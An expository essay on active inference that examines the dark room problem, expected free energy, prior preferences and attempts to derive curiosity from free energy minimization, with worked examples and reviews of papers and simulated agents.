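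They also ask how a prediction could make anyone act. A thirsty woman who predicts that she is drinking, and isn't, can remove the error by finding water or, often with less work, by dropping the prediction. The prediction will make her drink only if she can't revise it. But Klein, whose argument Sun and Firestone take up, notes that people do revise such predictions when they learn that the water is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike. A theorist could build these exceptions into the prediction, but with enough of them it would only describe what the woman does.

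In an unpublished note, *Predictive Processing* (2020), Klein attributes the dark room problem to the theory's lack of desires, drives or reward signals. He also doubts that error correction is always fast enough to control an animal's behaviour. Suppose someone opens the front door and sees an elephant. If her brain's error signal indicates only that her guess was wrong, she will need many guesses to arrive at an elephant. If the signal contains the whole difference between her guess and the elephant, it takes up as much capacity as a description of the elephant, so her brain saves nothing by sending the error instead. Klein accepts that error correction works well for some tasks, such as motor control, where speed can matter more than capacity. He argues that a mathematical description may fit behaviour perfectly without settling how the brain produces it.

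### Expecting the world to change

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thinks critics have considered too short a period. A dark room keeps surprise low only for a while, because the body will need food and the outside world will eventually intrude. People also have a very general expectation that the world changes. They therefore expect surprise to rise if they remain in any state too long, and over time they become less confident that they should stay in the room.

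A person who learned this expectation can also unlearn it. Suppose someone enters the room with no idea how often it changes, so she considers every hourly probability of a change, from 0 to 1, equally likely. After eight hours without a change, she puts the chance of one in the next hour at 1 in 10. After 98 hours, she puts it at 1 in 100. If she had long experience of a changing world, her estimate would fall more slowly, but every hour without a change would still be evidence that this room is different.

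The agent's body does change in the dark room, but predictably. Klein imagines lying in the dark and foreseeing his own decline: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Because he predicts his hunger, it creates no prediction error. It can drive him out only if his model gave hunger a low probability to begin with, and then the explanation depends on Friston's reply.

In a follow-up, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone also describe a "Homeostatic Room" where hunger is no reason to leave. It has a drip that supplies the right nutrients, a thermostat, and equipment for every other bodily need. If, as Hohwy has written, people's expected states are the ones that keep the body in balance, this room should suit them perfectly. Sun and Firestone think it unlikely that anyone would stay.

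### Exploring now to avoid surprise later

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give the reply most relevant to curiosity. An agent has to keep its prediction error low over the long run. If it knows little about the world outside the room, it will predict badly when it leaves, so it may do better to explore now and accept more error for a while. They represent the long run with expected free energy, which includes a reward for information. They maintain that such epistemic terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism". Other theorists dispute this. *Active inference* (2019) presents a standard argument that agents must expect to minimize expected free energy, but concedes that the argument doesn't settle how to construct that quantity.

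Seth and colleagues answer the charge of triviality by arguing that modellers can test their reply. Different versions of expected free energy imply different patterns of exploration, and researchers have used such models to predict where people look. Like Friston, they treat the free energy principle itself as a framework rather than a hypothesis to be tested.

Sun and Firestone reply that Seth and colleagues never specify how long the long run is. Suppose leaving a dark room would increase an animal's surprise by 2 nats today and reduce it by 0.1 nats on every later day. The animal should leave if it looks more than 20 days ahead and stay if it looks less far, so a theorist who can choose the horizon can explain either behaviour.

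Sun and Firestone also list things that people do although they learn little from them, such as replaying a favourite song or, for a terminally ill patient, finally taking the trip of a lifetime. Seth and colleagues had conceded that their approach might not explain rollercoasters and poetry "in the details", and had described such behaviour as rare. Sun and Firestone answer that art, adventure and charity are central to human life, and that anyone proposing a theory of everything about the mind can't set them aside to concentrate on eye movements. Expected free energy can account for replaying the song, because the agent may prefer to hear it, but this explanation relies on the agent's preferences rather than on information.

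A forum post, *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get*, proposes a solution that does not depend on the long run. When choosing, an agent can change only what it does, so it takes the action that its model makes most probable at that moment. Someone who likes food better than darkness is more likely to walk towards the food, however unpredictable the meal. The post acknowledges that a real liking for darkness could reverse the choice. The agent's preferences therefore explain what it does, and the room's predictability plays no part.

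### Optimism and learning progress

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, try to show that the predictions in Friston's reply are not arbitrary. An animal that acts on the world has to be somewhat more optimistic than the evidence warrants, because it brings about good outcomes by expecting them. Its body still expects adequate glucose during a famine, so the animal keeps looking for food. The optimism has to be limited, because an agent that expects too much is soon disappointed and lowers its confidence.

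On this account, a belief differs from a goal in its precision, the confidence an agent has in a prediction. An agent keeps a very precise prediction despite contrary evidence and changes the world to fit it, but revises an imprecise one. A child who thinks she is brilliant at maths, and then finds that she isn't, may turn a goal back into an ordinary belief. A hunger striker has temporarily given her political expectations more precision than the ones about her stomach. This is an answer to Klein's puzzle because predictions no longer have to be either fixed or revisable, and the agent can learn how firmly to hold each one.

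Van de Cruys and colleagues also say that agents favour activities in which prediction error falls faster than they expected. Researchers often call this learning progress. In a dark room the error is already close to zero and can hardly fall further. Pure noise offers no progress either, because the error stays high, but a game that the agent is getting better at offers plenty of it. Like epistemic value, learning progress fades once the agent has mastered the game, but it depends on how quickly errors are shrinking. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe the expectation of progress as "yet another force" that draws people to rich environments. An agent that cared only about its present error would not be drawn by progress, so this expectation still needs an explanation.

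They reject the charge that their theory can't be wrong. They argue that once a theorist has specified an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, everything else has to follow from minimizing error over the long term. They add that ordinary psychology is no less circular when it explains a gift to charity by the giver's desire to be charitable. This is a fair point against their critics, but the theory's predictions still depend heavily on the initial expectations the theorist supplies.

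Sun and Firestone think the appeal to optimism reintroduces desires, because what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. Most people would look forward to a feast with friends, while an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation. Evolution can't have settled what counts as optimistic for everyone, since ascetics are products of evolution too.

Another objection concerns pessimistic predictions. Suppose a woman is going out for the evening and predicts, from experience, that she will drink too much. If people act to make their predictions true, she should drink all the more, and any friends she has warned should encourage her. But she might instead take less cash and ask her friends to keep an eye on her. Similarly, investors who foresee a crash don't usually try to cause one.

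Expected free energy handles the pessimist easily because it keeps the agent's forecasts separate from its preferences. Suppose the woman gives herself an 80% chance of drinking too much if nobody is watching her and a 30% chance if a friend is. Her prior preferences put 90% on drinking moderately. The risk is then 1.36 nats without the friend and 0.15 with the friend, so she asks the friend to watch her and has no reason to fulfil her own forecast.

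Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that critics and defenders have both overlooked this separation. The view they call Humean holds that action requires a desire as well as beliefs. They agree with the critics that a theory containing only optimistic predictions has trouble meeting this requirement, but models built on expected free energy are different. The standard ones store the agent's beliefs about what each state produces, and about how actions change states, in two tables called A and B, and its preferred outcomes in a third table, C. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red.

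Those preferences guide action, and the agent doesn't revise them when the world fails to match, so they function as desires. The charge of relabeling is therefore correct, at least for expected free energy. Some modellers wouldn't take it as a criticism. Tschantz and colleagues, for instance, write that an agent's "goals and desires" enter the model as prior preferences. Others still claim to have eliminated the concept of value. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook in which Thomas Parr and his co-authors say that a prior belief "replaces the notion of value". The notation makes this reading easier. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that modellers usually write prior preferences with the same letter P as the generative model, although the probabilities an agent prefers mostly differ from those its model predicts.

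So Friston's reply succeeds if defenders of active inference accept that their agents want things. Their theory of action then works, but it no longer explains action by prediction alone.

### Does the agent need an accurate model?

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, examined the problem with a simulated agent. They attribute it mainly to the belief, inherited from traditional theories of cognition, that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent with an accurate model would come to predict darkness in a dark room, and would then have no prediction error to make it leave. But a model can be useful for action because it is wrong. For example, a robot that always expected a little more light than it sensed would keep moving towards a lamp.

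Similarly, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, think it is generally infeasible for an organism to model a natural environment comprehensively, and they look instead at sparse models of the interactions that matter to the organism.

But inaccuracy alone doesn't get an agent out of the room. A robot that always expected a little less light than it sensed would head for the darkest corner. The errors have to be biased in a helpful direction, so this reply needs a source for that bias as much as the appeal to optimism does.

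### Two agents beside a larder

Wanting food and wanting information are separate reasons to leave a dark room, and expected free energy includes both. We can test them separately with two simple agents. Each sits in a dark room next to a larder. It can stay and see darkness, or look into the larder and see either food or an empty shelf. What it sees there is correct 90% of the time.

The forager knows there is food in the larder, so it has nothing to learn. Its prior preferences give a probability of 0.9 to seeing food and 0.05 each to seeing darkness and an empty shelf. The learner has flat preferences, so it likes all three sights equally, and it thinks the larder is as likely to be empty as full.

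Flat preferences are not the same as having no preferences at all. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) interprets the absence of a preference as "liking whatever we predict will happen". As with the rat that preferred its own forecasts, only ambiguity then affects the agent's choice. In nats, the agents' scores are:

| Agent | G for staying | G for looking | Lower score |
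|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | 3.00 | 0.39 | Look |
| Learner, before it knows what is in the larder | 1.10 | 0.73 | Look |
| Learner, once it knows everything | 1.10 | 1.10 | Neither |
| Agent that likes whatever it predicts | 0 | 0.33 | Stay |

Interest in food alone is enough to make the forager leave the dark room, just as curiosity alone is enough for the learner. So walking out doesn't show that an animal is curious, and Friston's reply could be entirely right about an animal that never sought information for its own sake.

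After enough looks, the learner knows what is in the larder, and its scores for staying and looking are equal. If it chooses with probabilities proportional to e^−G, it does each half the time. It has no reason to prefer the larder to the dark, and would have no reason to eat if it could. Seth and colleagues' reply therefore explains why an ignorant agent leaves the room, but an agent that knows everything needs preferences to keep it from going back.

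The agent that prefers whatever it predicts stays in the dark from the start, because looking into the larder might give a misleading result and darkness never does. This agent comes closest to the one in the original argument, which wants only to predict correctly what it will see.

Hohwy's expectation of change works better in the learner than it did in the dark-room argument. Suppose the learner knows whether the larder is full, but believes there is a 5% chance each hour that someone will fill it if it is empty or empty it if it is full. Its uncertainty about the food grows to 0.20 nats after one hour and 0.63 nats after ten, close to the 0.69 it started with. This gives the learner a reason to look again, and it will keep going back as long as it believes the world changes.

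### Where prior preferences come from

Friston gives the usual answer, evolution, and Sims supports it with an argument about learning. Animals could learn some very general expectations from experience, such as that two solid objects can't occupy the same place, because every animal meets the same regularity. A cave animal's attraction to darkness is specific to its kind, so the animal can't have learned it from regularities that all species share.

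Sims then asks why an animal doesn't revise such an expectation when the world contradicts it. He suggests that the body keeps some expectations fixed. Cyanobacteria photosynthesize by day and fix nitrogen, a chemically incompatible process, by night. They switch between the two using an internal clock that keeps running without light. On Sims's reading, the clock's rhythm is a prior belief that no brain has to represent. If a bacterium photosynthesizes when its clock indicates night, phosphate builds up and resets the clock. The timing adjusts to the evidence, but the cycle still lasts about a day.

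Evolution can explain preferences only in creatures that have ancestors, and the ascetic shows that even then the explanation is rough. Van de Cruys and colleagues also trace preferences to habits, which gain precision through repetition, and to goals that children adopt from parents and peers. An artificial agent can also learn its prior preferences from others. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) infer them from the behaviour of experts, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from watching someone skilled at the task.

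But an agent that simply learns to prefer what it usually sees could end up back in the dark room. Suppose it sets its preferences by counting observations, starting with one imaginary sighting each of darkness, food and an empty shelf. After 97 observations in the dark, its preferred probability of darkness is 98/100, and the surprise of staying is only 0.02 nats. The agent in the blue world would come to prefer blue in the same way. Junker and colleagues stress that preferences need their own update rules, separate from those for beliefs, and note that modellers have written much less about how to update C (the preferences) than about how to update A and B.

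In most simulations the designer chooses the agent's preferences, and *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* notes that they usually stay constant during a run. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) illustrates how much depends on this choice. Before giving their agent any task, the designers considered having it prefer transitions that its world model treated as nearly certain, to reduce its prediction errors. They found that this preference led to the dark-room problem under the standard rule, which makes actions with low expected free energy more probable. They solved this by adjusting a scaling parameter so that the agent would select actions likely to improve its model.

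### An agent that prefers the dark

The formulas allow a preference for darkness, because prior preferences only have to be probabilities that add up to one. If we change the forager's preferences so that darkness gets 0.9 and the other two sights get 0.05 each, and make the agent unsure what is in the larder, staying scores 0.11 and looking scores 2.63. The agent chooses the lower score and stays, even though it could gain 0.37 nats of information by looking.

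The agent is still curious to some degree. It would leave the room to gain more than 2.89 nats of information, the amount it would get from learning which of 18 equally likely possibilities was true. With preferences of 0.99 for darkness and 0.005 for each of the other sights, the threshold would rise to 198 possibilities. A designer who wants the agent to stay in the dark can always make its preference for darkness strong enough to outweigh any finite amount of information it might gain outside.

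The free energy principle doesn't forbid an agent from staying in a dark room until it starves. Friston's tautology accounts for the agent's failure to persist, but starvation only affects which agents are left to observe. It doesn't change how the agent scores its policies before it dies. In a cave with plenty to eat, an animal with the same preferences could live out its life in the dark, with low expected free energy throughout.

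## Does information-seeking follow from minimizing free energy?

The agents in the T-maze and beside the larder sought information because expected free energy has a term that rewards it. Minimizing free energy makes an agent curious only if it requires the agent to score its policies by expected free energy. Friston and his co-workers argued in 2015 that it does. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues found a gap in that argument.

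### The argument from self-consistency

Millidge and colleagues restate the 2015 argument as a reductio ad absurdum. An agent has prior beliefs about which policy it will follow. According to the free energy principle, everything about the agent changes to minimize free energy, including whatever determines its choice of policy. If the agent did not expect to choose policies that minimize free energy in the future, it would choose other policies, and so it would not be an agent that minimizes free energy. The only self-consistent belief is that it will choose policies with low free energy. Since the agent doesn't know what it will observe, it must average over possible observations, and in the 2015 paper that average is taken to be the expected free energy, G.

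Even if every step before the last is right, the argument shows only that the agent minimizes some free energy of its future. An agent considering a policy has a forecast of a future state, q(s|π), and a belief it would hold about that state after an observation, q(s|o,π). Variational free energy scores the belief held after an observation, but G uses the forecast instead, and the argument does not justify the change.

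### The free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues keep the later belief and call the result the free energy of the future:

F_future(π) = E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln p(o,s)]

They require two things of any extension of variational free energy. It should still measure how far the agent's belief after an observation is from the generative model, and it should still be an upper bound on surprise. F_future meets the first requirement by definition. For the second, averaging the usual bound on surprise over the observations that the policy might bring gives

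F_future(π) = −E[ln p(o)] + E_o D[q(s|o,π) ‖ p(s|o)] ≥ −E[ln p(o)]

The right-hand side is the expected surprise relative to the agent's prior preferences, which equals the negative of the pragmatic value. An agent that lowers F_future therefore lowers an upper bound on its expected surprise.

Subtracting the epistemic value from F_future replaces ln q(s|o,π) with ln q(s|π), which turns it into expected free energy:

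G(π) = F_future(π) − E_o D[q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π)]

If the agent's inference is exact, G is lower than the expected surprise by the information the agent expects to gain. G is then a lower bound, so a low G doesn't guarantee low surprise. G is an upper bound only when the error in the agent's inference is larger than the information gain, which becomes less likely as inference improves.

For the fish considering a swim to an unfamiliar part of the lake, expected surprise is 0.780 nats, F_future is 0.837 and G is 0.469. A sharper sense of temperature could lower G further even if the fish's expected surprise stayed the same.

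Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term of G is "present by construction". They also review attempts to derive G as a proper upper bound. One attempt repeats the usual derivation with the forecast in place of the later belief. This produces the right expression inside the average, but the average treats observations and hidden states as independent. Thomas Parr's proof assumes instead that the belief after an observation equals the forecast. Under either assumption, the agent learns nothing about the hidden state from an observation, so these derivations yield G only where its epistemic value is zero.

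None of this is an objection to using G, since exploration may still reduce surprise in the long run. Millidge and colleagues accept this defence but note that engineers give the same justification for adding a curiosity bonus to a reward. They also cite a suggestion by Martin Biehl and co-workers that other intrinsic motives could replace G if the principle does not require it. One is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses.

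### Does the free energy of the future discourage exploration?

The paper goes further and says that F_future "actively discourages exploratory behaviour". It reaches this conclusion by writing the biased model as a likelihood times the forecast, which gives

F_future = −E[ln p(o|s)] + epistemic value

Information now raises F_future, so an agent that minimizes F_future should avoid information. However, the paper's main comparison of F_future with G places the agent's preferences differently for each. The model for F_future is p(o|s) q(s|π), with preferences in the likelihood p(o|s), while the model for G is p(o) q(s|o,π), with preferences in p(o).

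An appendix to the paper uses the same model for both, with preferences in p(o), as is usual in expected free energy. If inference is exact, the result is

F_future = E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln p(o) − ln q(s|o,π)] = −E[ln p(o)]

G = −E[ln p(o)] − epistemic value

If preferences enter through the likelihood for both, then

F_future = −E[ln p(o|s)] + epistemic value

G = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p(o|s) − ln q(s|π)] = −E[ln p(o|s)]

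The table shows both versions for the rat in the T-maze, with a cue that is right 90% of the time. In the likelihood version, how much the rat likes an outcome doesn't depend on the hidden state. As before, the figures are in nats and leave out a constant.

| Action | F_future, preferences in p(o) | G, preferences in p(o) | F_future, preferences in the likelihood | G, preferences in the likelihood |
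|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the cue | 0 | −0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Enter an upper arm | 1.5 | 0.807 | 2.193 | 1.5 |

When preferences are in p(o), reading the cue lowers G but doesn't change F_future. When preferences are in the likelihood, reading the cue raises F_future but doesn't change G. F_future and G always differ by the epistemic value.

Preferences can also concern hidden states, as the fish's do. F_future is then the risk over states plus the entropy of the predicted observations. For the fish, this is 0.144 + 0.693 = 0.837. A fish that minimized F_future would avoid any reading it couldn't predict, even one it could learn from.

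The claim that F_future discourages exploration is therefore too general, but the paper's main point holds because none of these versions rewards information for its own sake. An agent might still seek information as a means to something else. Millidge and colleagues analyze each time step separately, and they expect that deriving this kind of exploration will require a model that connects several steps and includes learning.

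### Two accounts by the same researchers

Three of the four people who wrote the 2020 letter on the dark room also wrote this paper, and the letter cites the paper's April 2020 preprint. The two texts disagree about where the epistemic terms come from. In the letter, Seth and colleagues say that these terms come out of the mathematics "instead of being bolted on ad hoc". The paper's September version derives G by subtracting information gain from a free energy that does not reward it.

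According to the letter, every way of writing expected free energy contains terms that promote exploration, and these terms appear only in inference over extended sequences. But F_future, the paper's candidate for the free energy of a policy, has no such term, and G has one even for a single step. The letter also says that the epistemic terms balance short-term and long-term free energy in a Bayes-optimal way, though the paper leaves the derivation of Bayes-optimal exploration to future work.

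Even according to the paper, information gain "falls naturally out of the EFE formalism" (EFE is expected free energy, or G), and that may be all the letter's claim amounts to. Anyone who adopts G doesn't need to add a separate bonus for information. But the letter's reply to the dark-room problem depends on showing that an agent that minimizes free energy over the long run must minimize G, and the paper's derivation undermines that step.

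### Matching a desired future

Millidge and colleagues propose a different starting point, on which an agent acts to make the future it predicts resemble the future it wants. They measure the difference with a divergence, which they call the free energy of the expected future:

D[q(o,s|π) ‖ p(o,s)] = E_s D[p(o|s) ‖ p(o)] − epistemic value

Here p(o|s) is the agent's unbiased likelihood, and p(o) represents its preferences. The epistemic value has the same sign as in G, but no one has to subtract it from another quantity to obtain it. Unlike G, the divergence becomes ordinary variational free energy once the agent knows the observation, so one objective can cover both perception and planning. The paper suggests that this could support an argument that the free energy principle requires the divergence, but it leaves open which objective, if any, the principle requires.

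This property can't settle the matter because F_future has it too. The divergence equals F_future minus the entropy of the predicted observations, and that entropy is zero once the agent knows what it has observed.

The paper also says that agents minimizing the divergence will show the same epistemic behaviour as agents minimizing G. That doesn't follow, because the other terms differ. If preferences enter through p(o) and inference is exact, the whole expression simplifies to

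D[q(o|π) ‖ p(o)]

This is the outcome risk from the earlier split of G, without the ambiguity term. It depends only on which observations the agent predicts and how much it likes them, not on what it would learn from them about hidden states.

Reading the cue scores −0.693 and staying scores 0, so the rat goes to the cue. But watching a screen that turns black or white at random also scores −0.693, and watching one with four random colours scores −1.386. Under G, both screens score 0. The paper acknowledges that its objective contains an additional exploratory term, which draws the agent towards uncertain outcomes. Here, that term makes the rat prefer the four-colour screen to the useful cue.

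In 2021, Millidge, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley built on this idea by distinguishing two classes of objective. Evidence objectives favour outcomes that are probable under the agent's preferences, as reward maximization does. Divergence objectives favour a predicted future that matches the desired one, and Millidge and colleagues trace information-seeking to this second class.

The rabbit spends half its time in a meadow, 30% by a hedge and 20% in a burrow. If those proportions are its preferences, an evidence objective keeps it in the meadow. A divergence objective treats them as proportions to reproduce, so staying in the meadow scores 0.69 nats, while a path that leads to the three places at random in those proportions scores 0. A theorist may have good reasons to model an agent this way, but the free energy principle, as Millidge and colleagues describe it, requires agents to minimize surprise,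 which is an evidence objective.

### Adding a constraint on predicted observations

*Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* starts with another objection to G. Variational free energy averages over a belief and contains the logarithm of that belief. G averages over observations and states but contains only the logarithm of the belief about states, so it doesn't have this form. Its definition also includes the posterior belief about states, which the agent is supposed to infer.

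The paper therefore uses the Bethe free energy, a variational free energy for beliefs that break up into small overlapping pieces. An algorithm can minimize it by passing messages between the parts of a model. For planning, the paper treats future observations as additional unknowns and adds the agent's preferences to the model as an extra factor.

Plain free-energy minimization produces no exploration. If the agent optimizes its beliefs fully, the score of a policy is −ln Σ p(o|π) p̃(o), where p(o|π) is the predicted probability of an observation under the policy and p̃(o) is its preferred probability. In the T-maze, staying and reading the cue both score 0, and entering an upper arm scores −2.31. The rat gambles because its optimized beliefs give a probability of more than 0.999 that the reward is in whichever arm it enters. Researchers call this optimistic inference because the agent treats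 its goal as already achieved and infers that it must have been lucky.

To restore exploration, the paper adds a constraint that the agent must predict one definite value for each future observation. The agent knows that it will observe something, but not what. In the paper's example, an agent with no preferences about the results chooses between two levers. One lever gives either of two results with equal probability, and the other always gives the same result. The plain Bethe free energy is 0 bits for both. With the constraint, it is 1 bit for the random lever and 0 for the reliable one, so the agent prefers the reliable one.

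The paper calls the reliable lever "informative", but this model has no hidden state, so the agent can't learn anything from either lever and is only choosing the more predictable result. A rat with flat preferences that used the constrained score to plan one step ahead would stay put, which scores 0, and avoid the cue, which scores 0.693 nats (1 bit) because the rat can't predict which way the cue will point.

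The paper's simulated agent, which plans two steps ahead in a T-maze, seeks out the cue and collects the expected reward in more versions of the maze than an agent using G does. The constraint can therefore lead to useful exploration. The paper attributes this to "self-evidencing", the pursuit of outcomes that the agent's model predicts well. Self-evidencing is closer to avoiding surprise than the epistemic term in G is, but it doesn't give the agent a general preference for information.

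### Epistemic priors

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, leave the form of variational free energy alone and change the generative model. Their model covers observations o, hidden states s, policies π and parameters θ. They multiply it by a preference prior over states, p̂(s), and by three "epistemic priors". The free energy is then

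F[q] = E_q[ln q(o,s,π,θ) − ln p(o,s,π,θ) − ln p̂(s) − ln p̃(π) − ln p̃(s) − ln p̃(o,s)]

and the epistemic priors are

p̃(π) ∝ exp(H[q(s|π)])

p̃(s) ∝ exp(−E_q(θ|s) H[q(o|s,θ)])

p̃(o,s) ∝ exp(D[q(θ|o,s) ‖ q(θ|s)])

The prior over policies favours policies that keep many future states possible. The prior over states favours states with predictable observations, and the joint prior favours observations from which the agent can learn about its parameters.

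Each prior supplies part of G. The preference prior contributes −E[ln p̂(s)], and subtracting the entropy of the states turns this into risk. The other two priors add ambiguity and subtract novelty. The free energy therefore becomes

F[q] = E_q[G(π)] + E_q[ln q(o,s,π,θ) − ln p(o,s,π,θ)] + constant

where G is risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. The second average is a complexity cost for beliefs that depart from the original model. So an agent that minimizes this free energy tends to choose policies with low G, and it can plan with the same kind of optimization that it uses for perception.

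Whether this counts as deriving curiosity depends on what justifies the priors. Nuijten and colleagues say openly that they constructed the priors so that G would appear. Millidge and colleagues obtained G by subtracting information gain from a free energy. The model of Nuijten and colleagues contains the exponential of an information gain, which the logarithm in F also turns into a subtraction.

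The same method would work for almost any other objective. Reversing the sign inside the joint prior, to give exp(−D[q(θ|o,s) ‖ q(θ|s)]), would leave the proof intact but produce an agent that avoids learning about its parameters. This agent would minimize variational free energy in the same sense. The result therefore shows that planning with G can be a form of free energy minimization, but not that free energy minimization leads to curiosity, because the curiosity comes from the chosen priors.

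These priors also depend on q, the belief the agent is optimizing. Normally a prior stays fixed during inference, which is why variational free energy bounds the surprise of a particular model. Here the model changes whenever the belief does, so the usual bound no longer applies. Nuijten and colleagues describe the task as finding a fixed point, a belief that minimizes a free energy whose priors depend on that same belief. They report that standard optimization converges reliably in all three test environments.

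### Three tests

Nuijten and colleagues compare their agent with two others that lack epistemic priors. One minimizes plain free energy with a preference prior, and the other adds a correction that keeps its plans from relying on lucky transitions. On the smaller tasks they also run standard expected free energy planning, which scores fixed sequences of actions, and sophisticated inference, which computes expected free energy recursively.

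Their T-maze has a starting place, a junction, two arms and a cue that is always right. The agent can move only between neighbouring places, so reading the cue takes extra steps. It plans four steps ahead and replans after each observation.

In the Reactivity Maze, the agent moves around a ring of five positions. A hidden context determines which of two positions is the goal. A knob with settings from 0 to 4 controls how reliable the agent's moves are. At 4 they always work, and at 0 they always send the agent to a safe place that it can't leave. The cue reveals the goal but then drops the agent at a random position. Finishing at the goal with the knob at 4 earns 1 point, finishing elsewhere on the ring with that setting loses 1, and the safe place earns 0.33.

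DoorKey, a standard benchmark, is much larger. The agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only a three-by-three patch of the grid. The existing software for sophisticated inference and standard planning needs a full list of states and observations, so neither method could run on DoorKey.

The first two tasks had 200 episodes each, and DoorKey had 100. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent succeeded and, where there was a cue, the percentage in which the agent read it.

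| Method | T-maze: success / cue | Reactivity Maze: success / cue | DoorKey: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 89 |
| Plain free energy | 48 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 |
| Free energy corrected for luck | 52 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 89 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | Not run |
| Standard expected free energy | 100 / 100 | 61 / 66 | Not run |

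In the T-maze, each agent without epistemic priors always chose the same arm and was right about half the time. In the Reactivity Maze, the plain agent always ended in the safe place, and the corrected agent did so in 64% of episodes. Agents using standard planning read the cue less often than those using sophisticated inference because standard planning scored fixed sequences of actions, which didn't account for the agent's ability to react to what it read.

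In DoorKey, epistemic priors did not change the success rate. The agent sees the key and the door as it moves around, so it doesn't need a detour to learn where they are. Nuijten and colleagues say that the priors "neither help nor hinder" here, but the corrected agent, which lacks them, was somewhat faster, averaging 27.3 steps compared with 30.7 for the agent that has them.

The experiments remove all the epistemic priors together, so they can't show what each contributes. In the T-maze, every place except the cue gives one of two observations at random. The first cue reading gives ln 2 nats of information about the reward's location, so the joint prior doubles the weight of that step. The prior over states halves the weight of every place except the cue. Together, the two priors make a step at the cue four times as probable as a step elsewhere, and half of this effect (in nats) comes from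 avoiding random observations. Nuijten and colleagues call the priors "necessary and sufficient" for information-seeking, but they tested them only as a full set.

The agent also learns to seek the cue late in the optimization. The free energy seems to have settled after about 500 steps, but the agent needs about 1,500 to succeed every time. Over that period, the probability that it first moves towards the cue rises from 0.05 to 0.41. With 1,500 steps, only one of the tested learning rates gave perfect results in the T-maze, while all of them did in the Reactivity Maze.

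### Wanting information and being able to use it

In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (July 2026), Nuijten and de Vries returned to the Reactivity Maze to separate an agent's interest in information from its ability to plan how to use it. They added an agent that has the epistemic priors but must plan its future actions independently of its future states and of the hidden context. It can still replan after each real observation, but it can't plan in advance to take different actions depending on which goal the cue indicates.

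This agent read the cue in all 100 episodes but succeeded in only one. The agent with the same priors and no such restriction also read the cue every time and succeeded in 98. Sophisticated inference succeeded in 95. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that the advantage of sophisticated inference comes from combining epistemic value with plans that can branch, and that a planner doesn't need a tree search to have both.

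With standard planning, the agent read the cue in 55 episodes and succeeded in 12, compared with 61% success in the first study. The results aren't directly comparable because the follow-up slightly reduced the penalty for reading the cue and changed what planned actions could depend on.

The restricted agent's curiosity barely helped it reach its goal. It kept reading the cue because the priors reward information whether or not the agent can use it.

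The agents without epistemic priors never read the cue in either study, but the way they planned kept them from finding it useful. In the first study, a planned action could depend at most on the agent's location, so what the cue revealed could not change the rest of the plan. In the follow-up, planned actions could depend directly on the hidden context, so the agent planned as though it would know the context without reading the cue. An agent whose plans depended on what it had read would have had a reward-based reason to visit the cue, since the right goal was worth 1 point and the safe place only 0.33.

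## Can expected free energy be derived from the physics of self-organizing systems?

The definition of variational free energy doesn't require agents to be curious, but Friston and several co-workers have also tried to derive curiosity from the physical laws that govern an agent and its surroundings as one system. Those laws make some courses of action more probable than others. If the probable ones always have low expected free energy, any system that obeys the laws minimizes expected free energy, whether or not anyone designed it to. An early version of the derivation assumes that the system has a steady state, and a later one assumes that the agent responds predictably to its surroundings.

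### Returning to a steady state

In his 2019 monograph, Friston considers systems that settle into a steady state, and he links their agency to expected free energy. Suppose something disturbs such a system. As it recovers, p_t, the probability distribution over the states it may be in at time t, moves towards p*, the steady-state distribution. The argument treats p_t as the agent's forecast and p* as its prior preferences, on the grounds that a system "prefers" the states it usually occupies. With e for the external states and x for the agent's own, expected free energy becomes

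G_t = E[ln p_t(e|x) − ln p*(e,x)]

and the divergence between the two distributions is

D[p_t ‖ p*] = G_t − H[p_t(x)]

where H is the entropy of the agent's own states. A divergence cannot be negative, so G_t can't fall below this entropy, and it reaches the entropy exactly in the steady state. The system's recovery therefore looks like a descent of G towards its lowest possible value.

However, the entropy changes during the recovery too. Suppose nothing matters except the location of the rabbit, which spends half its time in a meadow, 30% by a hedge and 20% in a burrow. If someone last saw it in the burrow, G starts at 1.61 nats and falls to 1.03 as the forecast spreads out to the usual proportions. If they last saw it in the meadow, G starts at 0.69 and rises to 1.03. The divergence from the steady state falls to zero in both cases, so the recovering system reduces that divergence, which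 is not the same as G.

This recovery does not require curiosity either. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature approaches its steady state without choosing between courses of action or finding anything out.

### Where does a system end?

The steady-state argument also needs a boundary between the system and everything else, and critics have focused on this boundary. In 2021, Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai gave counterexamples to Friston's original proof, which needed assumptions he had not stated. They also found that different papers define the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways.

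One difficulty is that the inside and outside of a system may remain statistically dependent even when the present state of the physical boundary between them is known. Suppose a gate in a cell wall opened or stayed shut at random yesterday, and a grain of salt moved inside if it opened. Today the gate's position is random again. Someone who knows only today's position can still find out whether the salt is inside by checking whether it is missing from the outside. The gate's present position is therefore not a Markov blanket, even though everything that passes between inside and outside goes through the gate.

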